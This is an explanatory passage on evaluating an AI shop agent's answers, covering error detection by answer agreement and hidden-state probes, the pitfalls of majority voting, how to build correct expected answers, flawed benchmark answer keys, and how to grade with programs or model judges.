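A detector based on disagreement can have a respectable AUROC and still be useless on repeated errors. In the worked example, suppose the tester makes enough runs to expose every unstable question, then ranks the answers from a single run by how much the other runs disagree. Each of the 80 repeated errors ties with 700 of the 810 correct answers, because neither shows any disagreement. The other 110 correct answers rank as more suspect than the repeated error, because they do show disagreement. The AUROC for repeated errors is therefore 0.5 × 700/810, or 0.43, which is worse than guessing. For the 110 unstable errors it is 0.93, and for all 190 errors together it is 0.72, within the range Mehta measured.

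Tan and colleagues measured this split on real models using two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers. The errors were all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.88 on inconsistent errors to 0.46 on self-consistent ones.

| Detection method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
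|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability the model gave its own wording | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on science questions, plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

A *probe* is a small program that learns to use the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text, to predict whether an answer is correct. Probes did best on self-consistent errors, though their performance also dropped. Either the hidden states differ less clearly between these errors and correct answers, or the probes missed the difference.

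Tan and colleagues then brought in a second model. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently, although newer models from different companies share mistakes more often than chance would predict. The researchers gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained another probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined the two scores:

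score = (1 − λ) × *s*₁ + λ × *s*₂

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the error scores from the first and second models' probes, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen using separate validation questions. In the table, combining the scores raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. The gains were largest when the second model was bigger and from a different family. When Llama-3.1-70B checked answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the combined score reached an AUROC of 0.879, and the second model's probe alone reached 0.874.

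That last figure matters to the shop because companies that sell access to a model seldom reveal its hidden states. The shop could instead have a separate open model read the agent's answers and train a probe on that model. It would first need a set of answers already marked right or wrong, preferably about returns and deliveries. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on one set of questions did little better than guessing on others, with AUROCs of 0.39–0.66. Training on several sets raised this to 0.73–0.91 for all but the smallest models. Their probes clearly beat semantic entropy on questions about common misconceptions, which are the most likely source of repeated errors, but only matched it on ordinary questions. The researchers supplied the right and wrong answers, so the probes may perform differently on answers that an agent writes itself.

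### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

Many current models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually also differ in size and training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. These and four other models each answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times.

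Althoubi measured how alike the wrong answers were with a *collision index*, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the same question are identical. If *n* runs are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the wrong answer *a*, the index is

*C* = Σₐ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Suppose five of eight runs get the headphones question wrong, three with "30 days" and two with "28 days". Then the index is *C* = (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4. It would be 1 if all five gave "30 days" and 0 if all five gave different answers. The benchmark figures below are averages of the index over every question with at least two wrong answers.

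| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

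Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability of ten increases would be about 1 in 1,000. They were not fully independent, though, because they used two closely related models and the same questions. Reasoning also reduced the number of wrong answers, so the index may have risen because only the trickiest questions remained. To check this, Althoubi compared only questions on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. Nine of the ten comparisons still had enough questions, and the index rose in all nine.

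Reasoning largely offset this by reducing the share of questions where fewer than half of the eight answers were right, which is where voting is most at risk. That share fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. With or without reasoning, voting on MATH-500 closed about a quarter of the gap between single-run accuracy and a perfect score. The shop would therefore probably get fewer wrong answers by switching reasoning on, but the remaining errors would be more likely to agree.

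### When voting makes the answer worse

The worked example favoured majority voting because the correct answer was always the most common one on unstable questions. Suppose instead that the agent gives the correct answer on 40% of runs and the same wrong answer on the other 60%. A single run is right 40% of the time, but a majority vote of three runs is right only 35% of the time, and the vote's accuracy falls towards zero as the tester adds more runs.

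Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting reduces the chance of a correct answer, using the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 64 answers per question from two small models. It did so on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on the remaining questions were larger than the losses. The average alone therefore hides the harm.

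Bahuguna found that agreement was not a reliable sign that an answer was correct. When at least three quarters of Qwen's answers agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 33.9% when fewer than half agreed. Llama's most agreed-upon answers were right only 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than its least agreed-upon ones. Llama's result is weak evidence about capable models, because its accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

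### Comparing models and comparing answers

Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models with higher self-consistency made more medical mistakes, even after controlling for each model's score on a medical benchmark. Within a single model, however, self-consistency did not predict which medical topics had more of these mistakes (the estimated effect fell from 1.12 to 0.15 and was not statistically significant).

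So the result is relevant to choosing a model, but it is not a reason to distrust a particular answer just because the model is consistent about it. Much of the link also depended on one of the twelve tests, in which a model had to give a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judge its own work. Physicians had flagged a similar mistake in questions about urgent care, where models gave roughly the right advice but left out a safety warning. The shop's agent could likewise state a return period but omit a condition.

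### Where repeated mistakes come from

Tan and colleagues did not establish what causes self-consistent errors. Researchers have since proposed several causes, and all of them could affect the same model.

One reason an agent repeats an error is that the model has learned a common misconception. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), all three extra answers repeated the original error on four of the nine trivia questions a DeepSeek model got wrong and two of the eight Sonnet got wrong. The repeated errors included a wrong attribution about a boxer and a wrong account of where ambulances originated. They look like misconceptions, but nobody traced them to false statements in the training data.

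In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) concluded that the overwhelming majority of errors by models that help assess mortgage applications came from false beliefs rather than chance. They prepared two sets of documents for each question and answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong when it had got the first wrong as when it had got the first right. For GPT-5.5 the ratio was 6.8.

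The ratio alone can't support that conclusion, because some questions are harder than others. In the worked example, when the agent gets a question wrong on one run, it has a 71% chance of getting it wrong on the next (135 of 190), compared with 6.8% after a correct run (55 of 810). The ratio is about 10.5, almost the same as Gemini's, even though 58% of that agent's errors come from unstable questions. The researchers' reading of 36 of Gemini's errors is better evidence. Eight came from gaps in knowledge of the field, such as the belief that every wire transfer is international. An agent with that belief would make the same mistake with many customers.

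Position habits have the most direct experimental support, but they affect only multiple-choice questions. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions and asked them again. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini fell from 50% to 29%, and it kept choosing the same content on only 35% of the questions. The full-sized GPT-4.1 fell from 46% to 39%. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, regardless of its content. The drops in accuracy are uncertain with only 48 questions, but some of the models' apparent certainty clearly depended on an option's letter. Position habits can't fully explain repeated errors, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated some wrong answers even after Zhang, Gondara and Novikova reordered the options. They also can't explain the headphones error, because customers don't give the agent a list of choices.

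Training may also narrow the range of answers a model gives. Ding suggests that the later stages of training, such as training on human ratings, can make a model give one answer more often without making that answer more likely to be right. Althoubi reports that Saha and colleagues (2026) found that models continued their reasoning in less varied ways after training on problems with checkable answers. That study looked only at correct solutions, so it did not show that the training makes wrong answers coincide. Wrong answers did coincide more in Althoubi's own experiment, but it switched reasoning on and off in a finished model and did not vary the training.

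Finally, a run may settle on a wrong answer early and never correct it. Bahuguna measured how strongly Qwen favoured its chosen option when it wrote the answer. Even in runs that disagreed with the majority, it typically favoured its own option by odds of hundreds of millions to one. Bahuguna infers that the preceding reasoning had already fixed the answer, although the measurement doesn't show at what point. It also doesn't explain why separate runs settle on the same answer, which Bahuguna leaves open. Althoubi attributes the agreement to the concentrating effect of reasoning, but that explanation fits Bahuguna's models poorly because they had no special training in long reasoning.

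For an agent that uses tools, the shared cause may be a bad first search. Mehta's agents tended to follow their first search to the end. Most of the experiments in this section involved models answering without tools, so they give little evidence of how common this is. A developer at the shop can test for it by giving the agent the page on opened electronics in place of its first search result. If the answer changes to 14 days, the first search caused the error.

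### What agreement is still good for

Agreement is still evidence that an answer is correct, though often weak evidence. All twelve of Ding's correlations were positive. In the finance test by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 34% of the answers with consistency below 0.8 were wrong, compared with 5.8% of those above it. Accepting only the more consistent answers kept 90% of all answers and cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Most of the errors were still among the accepted answers, but only because so few answers were rejected.

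On some tasks, agreement detects errors well. For the two Qwen3 models Althoubi tested, its AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.96, and slightly higher with reasoning switched off. For GPT-4.1 and the open models that Zhang, Tang and colleagues studied, it was between 0.61 and 0.85. Althoubi also tried to improve majority voting by weighting each vote with other signs of confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark gave a significant improvement.

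Voting can help with factual questions as well as reasoning. In *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?*, Hoshino, Honda and Zhang (2026) split a broad multiple-choice benchmark into questions that mainly need reasoning and questions that mainly need recall, and found that voting raised accuracy on both. Voting can help when the correct answer is the most common one but a single run sometimes misses it.

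Agreement can also save money. Using the stored GPT-4.1 answers, Ding simulated a rule that stops drawing answers once enough of them agree. The rule needed about 20 answers per question instead of 50, but the error rate stayed at 60%.

Extra answers are more useful when something outside the model can check them. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) found that additional samples give a checker more candidates to choose from, but that without a checker they "merely reinforce shared misconceptions". Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend that a company planning to filter answers by agreement first use a small sample with known answers to measure how many errors get through. If the shop's agent behaved like the one in the worked example, an employee who checked 100 unanimous answers against the written rules would expect to find about 10 wrong, and probably between 4 and 16.

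## Obtaining an expected answer

An employee who checks the agent's answers against the shop's written rules has to work out the right answer to each question. If the shop records these right answers, it can use them to test every later version of the agent, as long as the rules stay the same. But a wrong record causes the same mistake in every test that uses it, so the shop needs to know where its expected answers come from and how each source can produce wrong ones.

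### Five ways to get one

The shop could ask an expert, such as its returns manager. Experts can settle questions that no document answers directly, such as which of two conflicting rules applies, but they are slow. For *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues worked with business and finance experts to write 160 questions with full answers. Each question took about an hour, and they checked every answer at least twice.

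A program can instead compute the answer from data. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) did this for perovskite solar cells, an experimental alternative to silicon cells. It used 45,441 records of individual devices to compute 755 answers, including median efficiencies and counts of papers that met some condition. Gathering hundreds of records by hand for each question would be impractical, but once the program works, answering another question takes almost no extra work. The shop could compute the last day for a return from the delivery date and product type in its order database.

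For facts stated in text, the tester can pick a passage, take the answer from it, and then write a question to match. The source is then certain to contain the answer, and anyone can check it by reading a few lines. But the question may be unrealistic or incomplete because the tester has already read the passage. After reading the rule for opened electronics, they may ask "What is the return period for opened electronics?", which makes the right page easy for the agent to find, though few customers would put it that way. Or they may ask "How long do I have to return headphones?" and forget to mention that the box is open.

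A model can also draft the expected answer from a source that the tester supplies. This is much faster than asking an expert, but the answer's quality depends heavily on the source. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave two small models factual questions from the HaluEval benchmark, which includes a supporting text for each question. Without the text, Llama-3.1-8B got 31.6% right and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 44.6%. With the full text they got 92.6% and 94.8%, and with half of it they got about 80%. When given the text for a different question, both got about 20%, well below their scores with no text.

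The easiest method is to let a model answer from memory, without a source. Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, came with reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for the mathematics and reasoning questions. When Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 of these answers by hand, 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asked for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), which is 3. GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got an area of zero and concluded that the three points lay on a line. Newer models would make far fewer such mistakes, but no model can recall facts that were not in its training data, such as the return rules of a shop it has never read about.

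### What a correct reference is worth

Krumdick and colleagues also measured how much a good reference helps a judge. Six models answered their 160 questions and the 40 from MT-Bench, producing 1,200 responses. Three analysts with finance degrees labelled each response, and the researchers dropped the 13% on which the analysts reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then acted as judges. In one test, the judge saw a right and a wrong response to the same question and had to pick the right one. The table shows the agreement, measured by kappa, between the analysts and three of the judges.

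| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Reference written by the judge | Reference written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

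Without a human-written reference, the judges did badly at grading answers to questions they could not answer themselves. An average over all questions can hide this, because a strong judge answers most of them correctly. Letting the judge write its own reference first helped only on questions it could answer correctly.

A weak judge with good references did better than a stronger judge with its own. On the questions that each judge got wrong, the small Qwen model reached 0.63 with human-written references, while GPT-4o reached 0.16 with references it wrote itself. The comparison is rough because the two judges got different questions wrong, but Krumdick and colleagues report the same ordering for overall agreement.

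The judges did nearly as well with GPT-4o's references as with human-written ones when the researchers used only the GPT-4o references that people had judged correct. They conclude that checking model-written answers is sufficient, which helps teams that can't spend an hour on every question. They also warn that a judge working from its own references becomes more lenient towards its own responses.

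Incorrect references led judges to fail many correct responses, although a judge sometimes identified the mistake and disregarded the reference. A slightly wrong reference could be worse than no reference or one for a different question.

The models in that study are now old, but Han and colleagues found a similar pattern with a recent model. They built six question-answering systems on the same small model, gave five of them some way to search the solar-cell literature, and collected 4,530 answers. Only 20.4% were correct. Three judges then graded the answers using the computed answer, the passages the system had retrieved, or only the question and the system's answer. Each cell gives the share of verdicts that matched the truth, with kappa in brackets.

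| Judge | With the expected answer | With retrieved passages | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.4% (0.98) | 86.1% (0.58) | 84.9% (0.56) |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.4% (0.67) | 67.7% (0.23) | 55.2% (0.09) |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% (0.62) | 70.5% (0.25) | 49.2% (0.11) |

Because 79.6% of the answers were wrong, a judge that rejected every answer would have been right 79.6% of the time. Without an expected answer, Opus beat that by only about five points. Qwen3-8B did slightly better than Opus when it was given the expected answer.

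The retrieved passages hardly helped Opus, because eight passages cannot confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers. With them, Opus estimated the overall accuracy at 20.8%, which was almost exactly right but misleading, because it failed a third of the correct answers and passed 9% of the wrong ones. Even when a question concerned a single paper, Opus passed 30% of the wrong answers with passages and 35% without. A paper may report efficiencies for several devices, and a judge that cannot identify which device the question means can accept the wrong figure.

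The most convincing wrong answers came from a system that could query the database of records. Opus accepted 46.6% of them as correct without the answer key, 26.0% when it saw the queries and their results, and 0.8% when it saw the key. The shop's agent also looks things up in a database, so a precise but wrong refund amount may also look right.

The 99.4% figure comes from an easy kind of comparison. The judge received the key and the scoring program's tolerance rule, such as "within 1%" for a single value, so it mostly had to find a number in a short text and apply the rule. There is more room for disagreement about whether a free-text answer about a return policy is correct.

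### Questions with many good answers

Kumar and colleagues compared giving a judge the expected answer with giving it the source text. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 pairs of right and wrong answers to HaluEval's factual questions, and measured its *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5. The judge scored 0.645 with neither, 0.852 with the source text and 0.919 with the expected answer. The last score is partly inflated because the right answers in the test simply repeated the expected answer. A fairer comparison is the share of wrong answers the judge caught, which was 88% with the expected answer and 85% with the source text.

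News summaries gave the opposite result. The judge had to find sentences in a summary that the original article did not support. Sometimes it also received a correct summary written by a person.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| The human-written summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| The article | 0.769 | 31% |
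| The article and the human-written summary | 0.618 | 70% |

Giving the judge a correct summary along with the article removed most of the improvement that the article alone had produced. Two good summaries of one article can select different facts, and Kumar and colleagues think the judge flagged true sentences because the human-written summary didn't mention them. The experiment tested only one judge on one set of articles, although two repeat runs gave nearly the same scores.

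The shop gets questions of both kinds. "How long do I have to return these?" has one right answer, so an expected answer helps. If a customer asks what to do about headphones that keep disconnecting, one good reply may suggest resetting them and another may explain the warranty. A judge given the warranty reply as a sample may mark the advice about resetting as a mistake. For that question, the result on summaries suggests giving the judge the help page without a sample reply.

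### How expected answers go wrong

Some expected answers are false, and a single mistake in a program can produce many of them. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) reports an audit of nine benchmarks that test whether models can apply written rules. The audit found such a mistake in RuleArena Tax, where models calculate the tax a person owes. The instructions say to enter zero if a subtraction gives a negative result, but the program that computed the expected answers kept the negative number. In one case it calculated a refund of $387, while the rules as written gave a tax bill of $703, so a model that followed the instructions failed the test.

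Faulty programs can also produce correct answers by luck. In another tax benchmark, Xiao and Cai found a program that gave two exemptions to a taxpayer's father and none to the taxpayer, when each should have received one. The total was still $4,000, so checking the final answer did not reveal the error, but the same program could give the wrong total for a taxpayer with a different family.

Computed answers also depend on the accuracy of the records. Han and colleagues traced six of their 755 answers to doubtful entries, most of which probably described cells measured under indoor light instead of standard sunlight. Removing those six questions barely changed their results.

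People who write answers can share a misconception too. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 study of invalid benchmark questions, found many answer keys that treated growth or depreciation at a constant percentage rate as if it were linear.

A correct expected answer can go out of date. In July 2024, India raised both its tax on long-term gains from shares and the amount exempt from it. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, asked agents about a sale in 2026 on which the tax was 26,145 rupees. The old rule gives 23,516. GPT-4.1, whose training data ended before the change, kept applying the old rule and was wrong on all five runs. When they put the current rule in its instructions, it was right on all five. A tester who had asked GPT-4.1 to write the expected answer from memory would have recorded the outdated figure.

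An expected answer can also be so narrow that correct answers fail because they take another form. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, a 2026 study of questions about images, had a language model review answers that the official scoring programs had rejected. On the ST-VQA benchmark, the reviewing model accepted between 28% and 48% of these answers, depending on which model had given them. It saw only text, not the images, so it may have wrongly accepted some answers.

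The hardest fault to spot is an answer based on a different reading of the question. Yadav and colleagues give the example "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" An investor in this Indian fund may hold a cheaper or more expensive plan, may have invested monthly or all at once, and may be asking about three years or five. They computed correct figures for five readings, ranging from 13.66% to 15.67% a year. An answer key with only one of these figures would fail an agent that correctly gave another, and would pass an agent that guessed the reading without telling the customer.

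A model judge is unlikely to notice by itself when an answer assumes one reading of a vague question without saying so. Yadav and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol to grade answers to vague financial questions, and gave it the data and a description of each field. It passed 42 of 52 answers that had this problem. They recommend computing a separate answer for every reasonable reading, though they have not tested whether this helps judges grade more accurately.

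Sometimes the question is clear but the expected answer doesn't match it. Xiao and Cai found a question about who, other than a colleague or a trade union representative, could accompany a worker to a grievance meeting. The expected answer listed both anyway. It would have suited another question in the same benchmark, which had the same background story but left out the exclusion.

### How often published answer keys are wrong

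RuleArena Tax gives the clearest figure because Xiao and Cai could trace the fault and recompute everything that depended on it. Restoring the missing zero changed 27 of the 300 expected answers, or 9%. This figure covers only one mistake, so the full error rate could be higher. For ArabicMMLU, a large set of exam questions in Arabic, *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that wrong answer keys limit a perfect model's score to about 96%.

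Expert-written keys can be much worse when the questions are hard. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed six benchmarks. In one, on condensed matter theory, they repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped another. Some repairs corrected the expected answer, and others added a missing assumption to the question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol then scored 87.2%, up from 61.0%.

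The same model's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert-written questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the physicists removed flawed questions, which cut the set from 202 to 116. They re-examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. Removing 86 questions that a model nearly always fails is enough to produce a rise of that size. The removals may all have been justified, but nobody checked the questions the model had passed for wrong answer keys, so the corrected score may be somewhat too high.

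Errors in the expected answers matter more as agents improve. Suppose an agent answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, 950 of the expected answers are correct, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. About 47 or 48 of the agent's correct answers will be marked wrong because the expected answer is wrong, and about as many of its wrong answers will be rightly marked wrong against a correct expected answer. About half of the apparent failures are therefore correct answers. On three physics benchmarks built from public exercises, Ansari and colleagues attributed 148 of 152 apparent failures to the question, the expected answer or the grading program, and only four to the model.

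Errors in an answer key may affect the ranking of models less than their scores. *From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit 612 medical exam questions, most of which had split the leading models or been missed by all twelve models in the study. Claude chose its own answer to each question before rating the key. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, then re-examined every complaint and upheld 125. These complaints were that the key was wrong, outdated or ambiguous, or that it ignored an equally good alternative. Removing those questions raised every model's score by two to three points but left the ranking almost unchanged. No clinician has confirmed the 125 complaints, and the 612 questions were not a random sample, so the audit doesn't give an error rate for the whole exam.

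Audits like this one suggest that reviewers can find wrong keys with less work by starting with the questions that good models fail. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed by hand every multiple-choice statistics question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam and none in two other exams. However, the models' failure on a question doesn't prove that its key is wrong. *From Small to Large* found 94 questions that no model had solved and on which at least eight of the twelve agreed on an answer that was not the key. The objection to the key was upheld for 59 of these questions but not for the other 35. The method also can't find a wrong key that matches the models' own mistake.

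Testers can also find contradictory expected answers without using a model. Xiao and Cai searched a benchmark of policy violations for records that were identical in everything a model would see, and found 279 groups in which the expected answers contradicted each other. In each group, either at least one answer is wrong or the records have lost a detail that once distinguished them.

### Writing one well

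A tester can prevent many of these faults while preparing the answer. Suppose the shop has a model draft expected answers from its help pages. The finished record for the headphones might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | I opened my new headphones. They work fine but I don't like them. How long do I have to return them? |
| Source and date | Returns page, section on opened electronics, version of 1 December 2026 |
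| Supporting passage | "Opened electronics may be returned within 14 days of delivery." |
| Expected answer | 14 days from delivery |
| Also acceptable | Two weeks; a fortnight; the correct last date, if the customer gives the delivery date |
| Confirmed by | Returns manager, from the rules, before seeing the draft |

The tester first records the source of the expected answer and the source's date. If the shop extends the period to 21 days in January, the tester can search the records for that page to find every expected answer that needs rechecking. Without the date, an agent that had correctly read the new rule would start failing the test.

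Next, the model copies out the passage that supports the answer. A short passage is easier to check than a whole page, but it has to contain everything the answer depends on. Xiao and Cai describe a tax question whose expected answer was correct under the full law, but the extract supplied with it left out the table of tax rates. At the shop, a passage with only the general 30-day rule would also be incomplete. The tester has to look for exceptions elsewhere in the rules, because a model given only the general page will write "30 days" and quote a genuine sentence in support.

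The model writes the shortest complete answer it can from the passage. A judge might fail a correct reply for omitting any extra detail, as happened with the news summaries. But if the expected answer were only "14 days", a judge would pass a reply that counted from the date of the order, so the record includes "from delivery". For a calculation, the tester can keep the working in a separate part of the record for a checker to follow.

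The tester then lists other acceptable forms of the answer. For numbers, the tester sets a tolerance in advance. Han and colleagues allowed 1% for a single value and 5% for a median, and required counts to be exact. For text, the tester mainly has to decide whether to accept doubtful cases, such as a calendar date.

A second, independent source should then confirm the answer. When Xiao and Cai reran the program behind part of a bankruptcy benchmark, it reproduced the published values, including some that conflicted with the benchmark's own final answers. A person who only approves drafts can add just as little. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a post on a University of New Hampshire site, calls this the "rubber-stamping trap" and argues that people should take the initiative in writing and auditing the material. This is compatible with Krumdick and colleagues' finding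 that checked model answers are good enough, because that finding holds only for answers that someone has really checked. The shop can get most of the benefit of both approaches by having the returns manager answer from the rules before looking at the draft.

The last step is to discard or rewrite questions that have more than one reasonable reading. The headphones question includes "They work fine" because a faulty pair might fall under a different rule. Rewriting is often enough. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a benchmark on Islamic scholarship, reworded 82 questions during a final audit and clarified, completed or corrected 78 expected answers.

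If the shop discards every ambiguous question, it won't learn how its agent handles ones like "Can I return my headphones?", which customers will go on asking. It can keep that question by recording an answer for each reading (30 days if the box is unopened, 14 if it is open) and accepting a reply that gives both or asks the customer which applies. A reply that gives only one period, without saying which case it covers, would fail.

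## Asking a model to compare the two answers

Once the shop has recorded "14 days from delivery" as its expected answer, a program or a language model has to compare it with the agent's answer. A model can handle almost any wording, but every verdict costs money and some are wrong, so a program is better for answers in a form it can read reliably.

### When a program should compare

Numbers are the clearest case. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of agents that analyse biological data, can accept an agent's number *x* if it is close enough to the true value *t*, in absolute or relative terms:

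|*x* − *t*| ≤ ε  or  |*x* − *t*| / |*t*| ≤ ε

In one example, the correct number of cells is 1,374,915, and the program accepts answers within 50 of it because competent analysts may filter the data in a slightly different order. The shop can require an exact match for a return period, but it might allow a refund amount to differ by a penny.

The program also has to read the unit and ignore irrelevant numbers. The scorer in *EvoSkill* (2026) looks for words such as "million" near each number and converts the number before comparing. It usually skips numbers between 1900 and 2100, so the year in "reported in 2023" doesn't count as an answer.

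Agents make this harder because their output includes so much of their working. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, ran a data-analysis agent on 153 questions with numerical answers, and a person judged 72 of its answers correct. A program that took the last number in the output marked 19 of those 72 as correct. A program that first looked for the passage most likely to contain the answer marked 62 as correct, and the total rose to 70 when a language model re-examined the answers this second program had rejected. None of the three methods marked any of the 81 wrong answers as correct, but the person had seen the automatic grades, so the human check was not blind.

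Those results depended on sending the agent a follow-up message to request a single number whenever its answer was unclear. Without that message, the program and the model together recognised only 25 correct answers. A tester can avoid much of this trouble by having the agent put its final answer in a fixed place.

Identifiers should match exactly, since an order number with one wrong digit may belong to another customer. The program converts both dates to one format before comparing them. Whoever writes the program needs to know which format the agent uses, because 03/12/2026 is 3 December in Britain and 12 March in the United States.

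If the agent takes an action that changes a database, such as issuing a refund, the program can compare the database with its expected state, as in *τ-bench*. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) lists several other benchmarks that work this way. WorkBench checks 690 workplace requests against the expected contents of five databases. AppWorld also fails an agent for making changes that nobody requested, which would catch an agent that refunded the right order but also cancelled another.

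A tester can also check answers with a program before using a judge. For search questions, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) accepts any answer that exactly matches one on its list and sends only the others to a judge. The tester then pays for fewer judge calls.

### What string matching and entailment get wrong

Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the expected answer or are more specific than it. In *PoTRE* (2026), it rejected "Aspergillosis", a fungal infection, because the expected answer was "Fungal infection".

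A looser program accepts any reply that contains the expected text. It would pass "The limit of 14 days from delivery applies only to phones, so you have 30 days."

Entailment tests have a different weakness, which is that they can't check details the expected answer leaves out. Suppose the agent replies "You have 14 days from delivery, and we pay the return postage." A test that only requires the reply to entail the expected answer passes it, even if customers have to pay the postage themselves. A test that requires entailment in both directions fails the reply even if the shop does pay, because the expected answer doesn't mention postage.

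In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared several graders on 384 answers to factual questions, after annotators had looked up the facts. The graders included BEM and PEDANTS, two models trained to recognise equivalent answers, but the study did not test entailment itself. Each grader scored answers from 0 to 1.

| Grader | Average credit given to wrong answers | Average credit withheld from correct answers |
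|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1% | 82% |
| Reply contains the expected text | 6% | 28% |
| BEM | 40% | 15% |
| PEDANTS | 32% | 16% |
| Language model giving a yes-or-no verdict | 3% | 20% |

The two trained models were far too lenient. The language model rarely accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected about a fifth of the correct ones, often because the answer key was incomplete.

### What the judge sees and returns

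The judge needs the question, the expected answer with any acceptable alternatives, and the agent's reply. It needs the question because a reply of "14" is complete if the customer asked how many days they have, but unclear if they asked when the period ends.

The tester should usually not show the judge the record of the agent's actions. An agent that told the customer "30 days" may have opened both help pages, so its record would also contain "14 days", and the judge might give it credit for opening the right page. The tester should include the record when the test is about the actions themselves, such as whether the agent checked the order before issuing a refund.

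The judge should compare the answers and leave the question alone. *CorpusQA* (2026) instructs its judge to decide whether two answers are equivalent "without attempting to solve the original problem". A short prompt for the shop could read:

> You will see a customer's question, the expected answer, a list of other acceptable answers, and an agent's reply. Treat the expected answer as correct and do not work out your own.  
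> CORRECT: The reply commits to the expected answer or an acceptable alternative, in any wording or equivalent unit, and says nothing that contradicts it.  
> INCORRECT: The reply commits to a different answer, even tentatively, or adds something that changes the expected answer.  
> NOT ATTEMPTED: The reply does not commit to any answer.  
> Write one sentence comparing the reply with the expected answer. Then write one of the three verdicts on a new line.

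Suppose the agent replies, "You have 30 days to return your headphones." The judge should write that the reply gives 30 days while the expected answer is 14 days from delivery, and then return INCORRECT. It should return INCORRECT for each of the agent's ten identical replies, because its input doesn't include how often they agree. It should mark "You've got a fortnight from the day they arrived" as CORRECT.

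Some testers ask for only the verdict. The judge in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) replies with exactly one word, which is cheap and easy for a program to read. The extra sentence in the shop's prompt lets an employee see why an answer failed. If the judge returns anything but one of the three verdicts, the program should rerun the judge, because recording a badly formatted verdict as a fail would count the judge's mistake against the agent.

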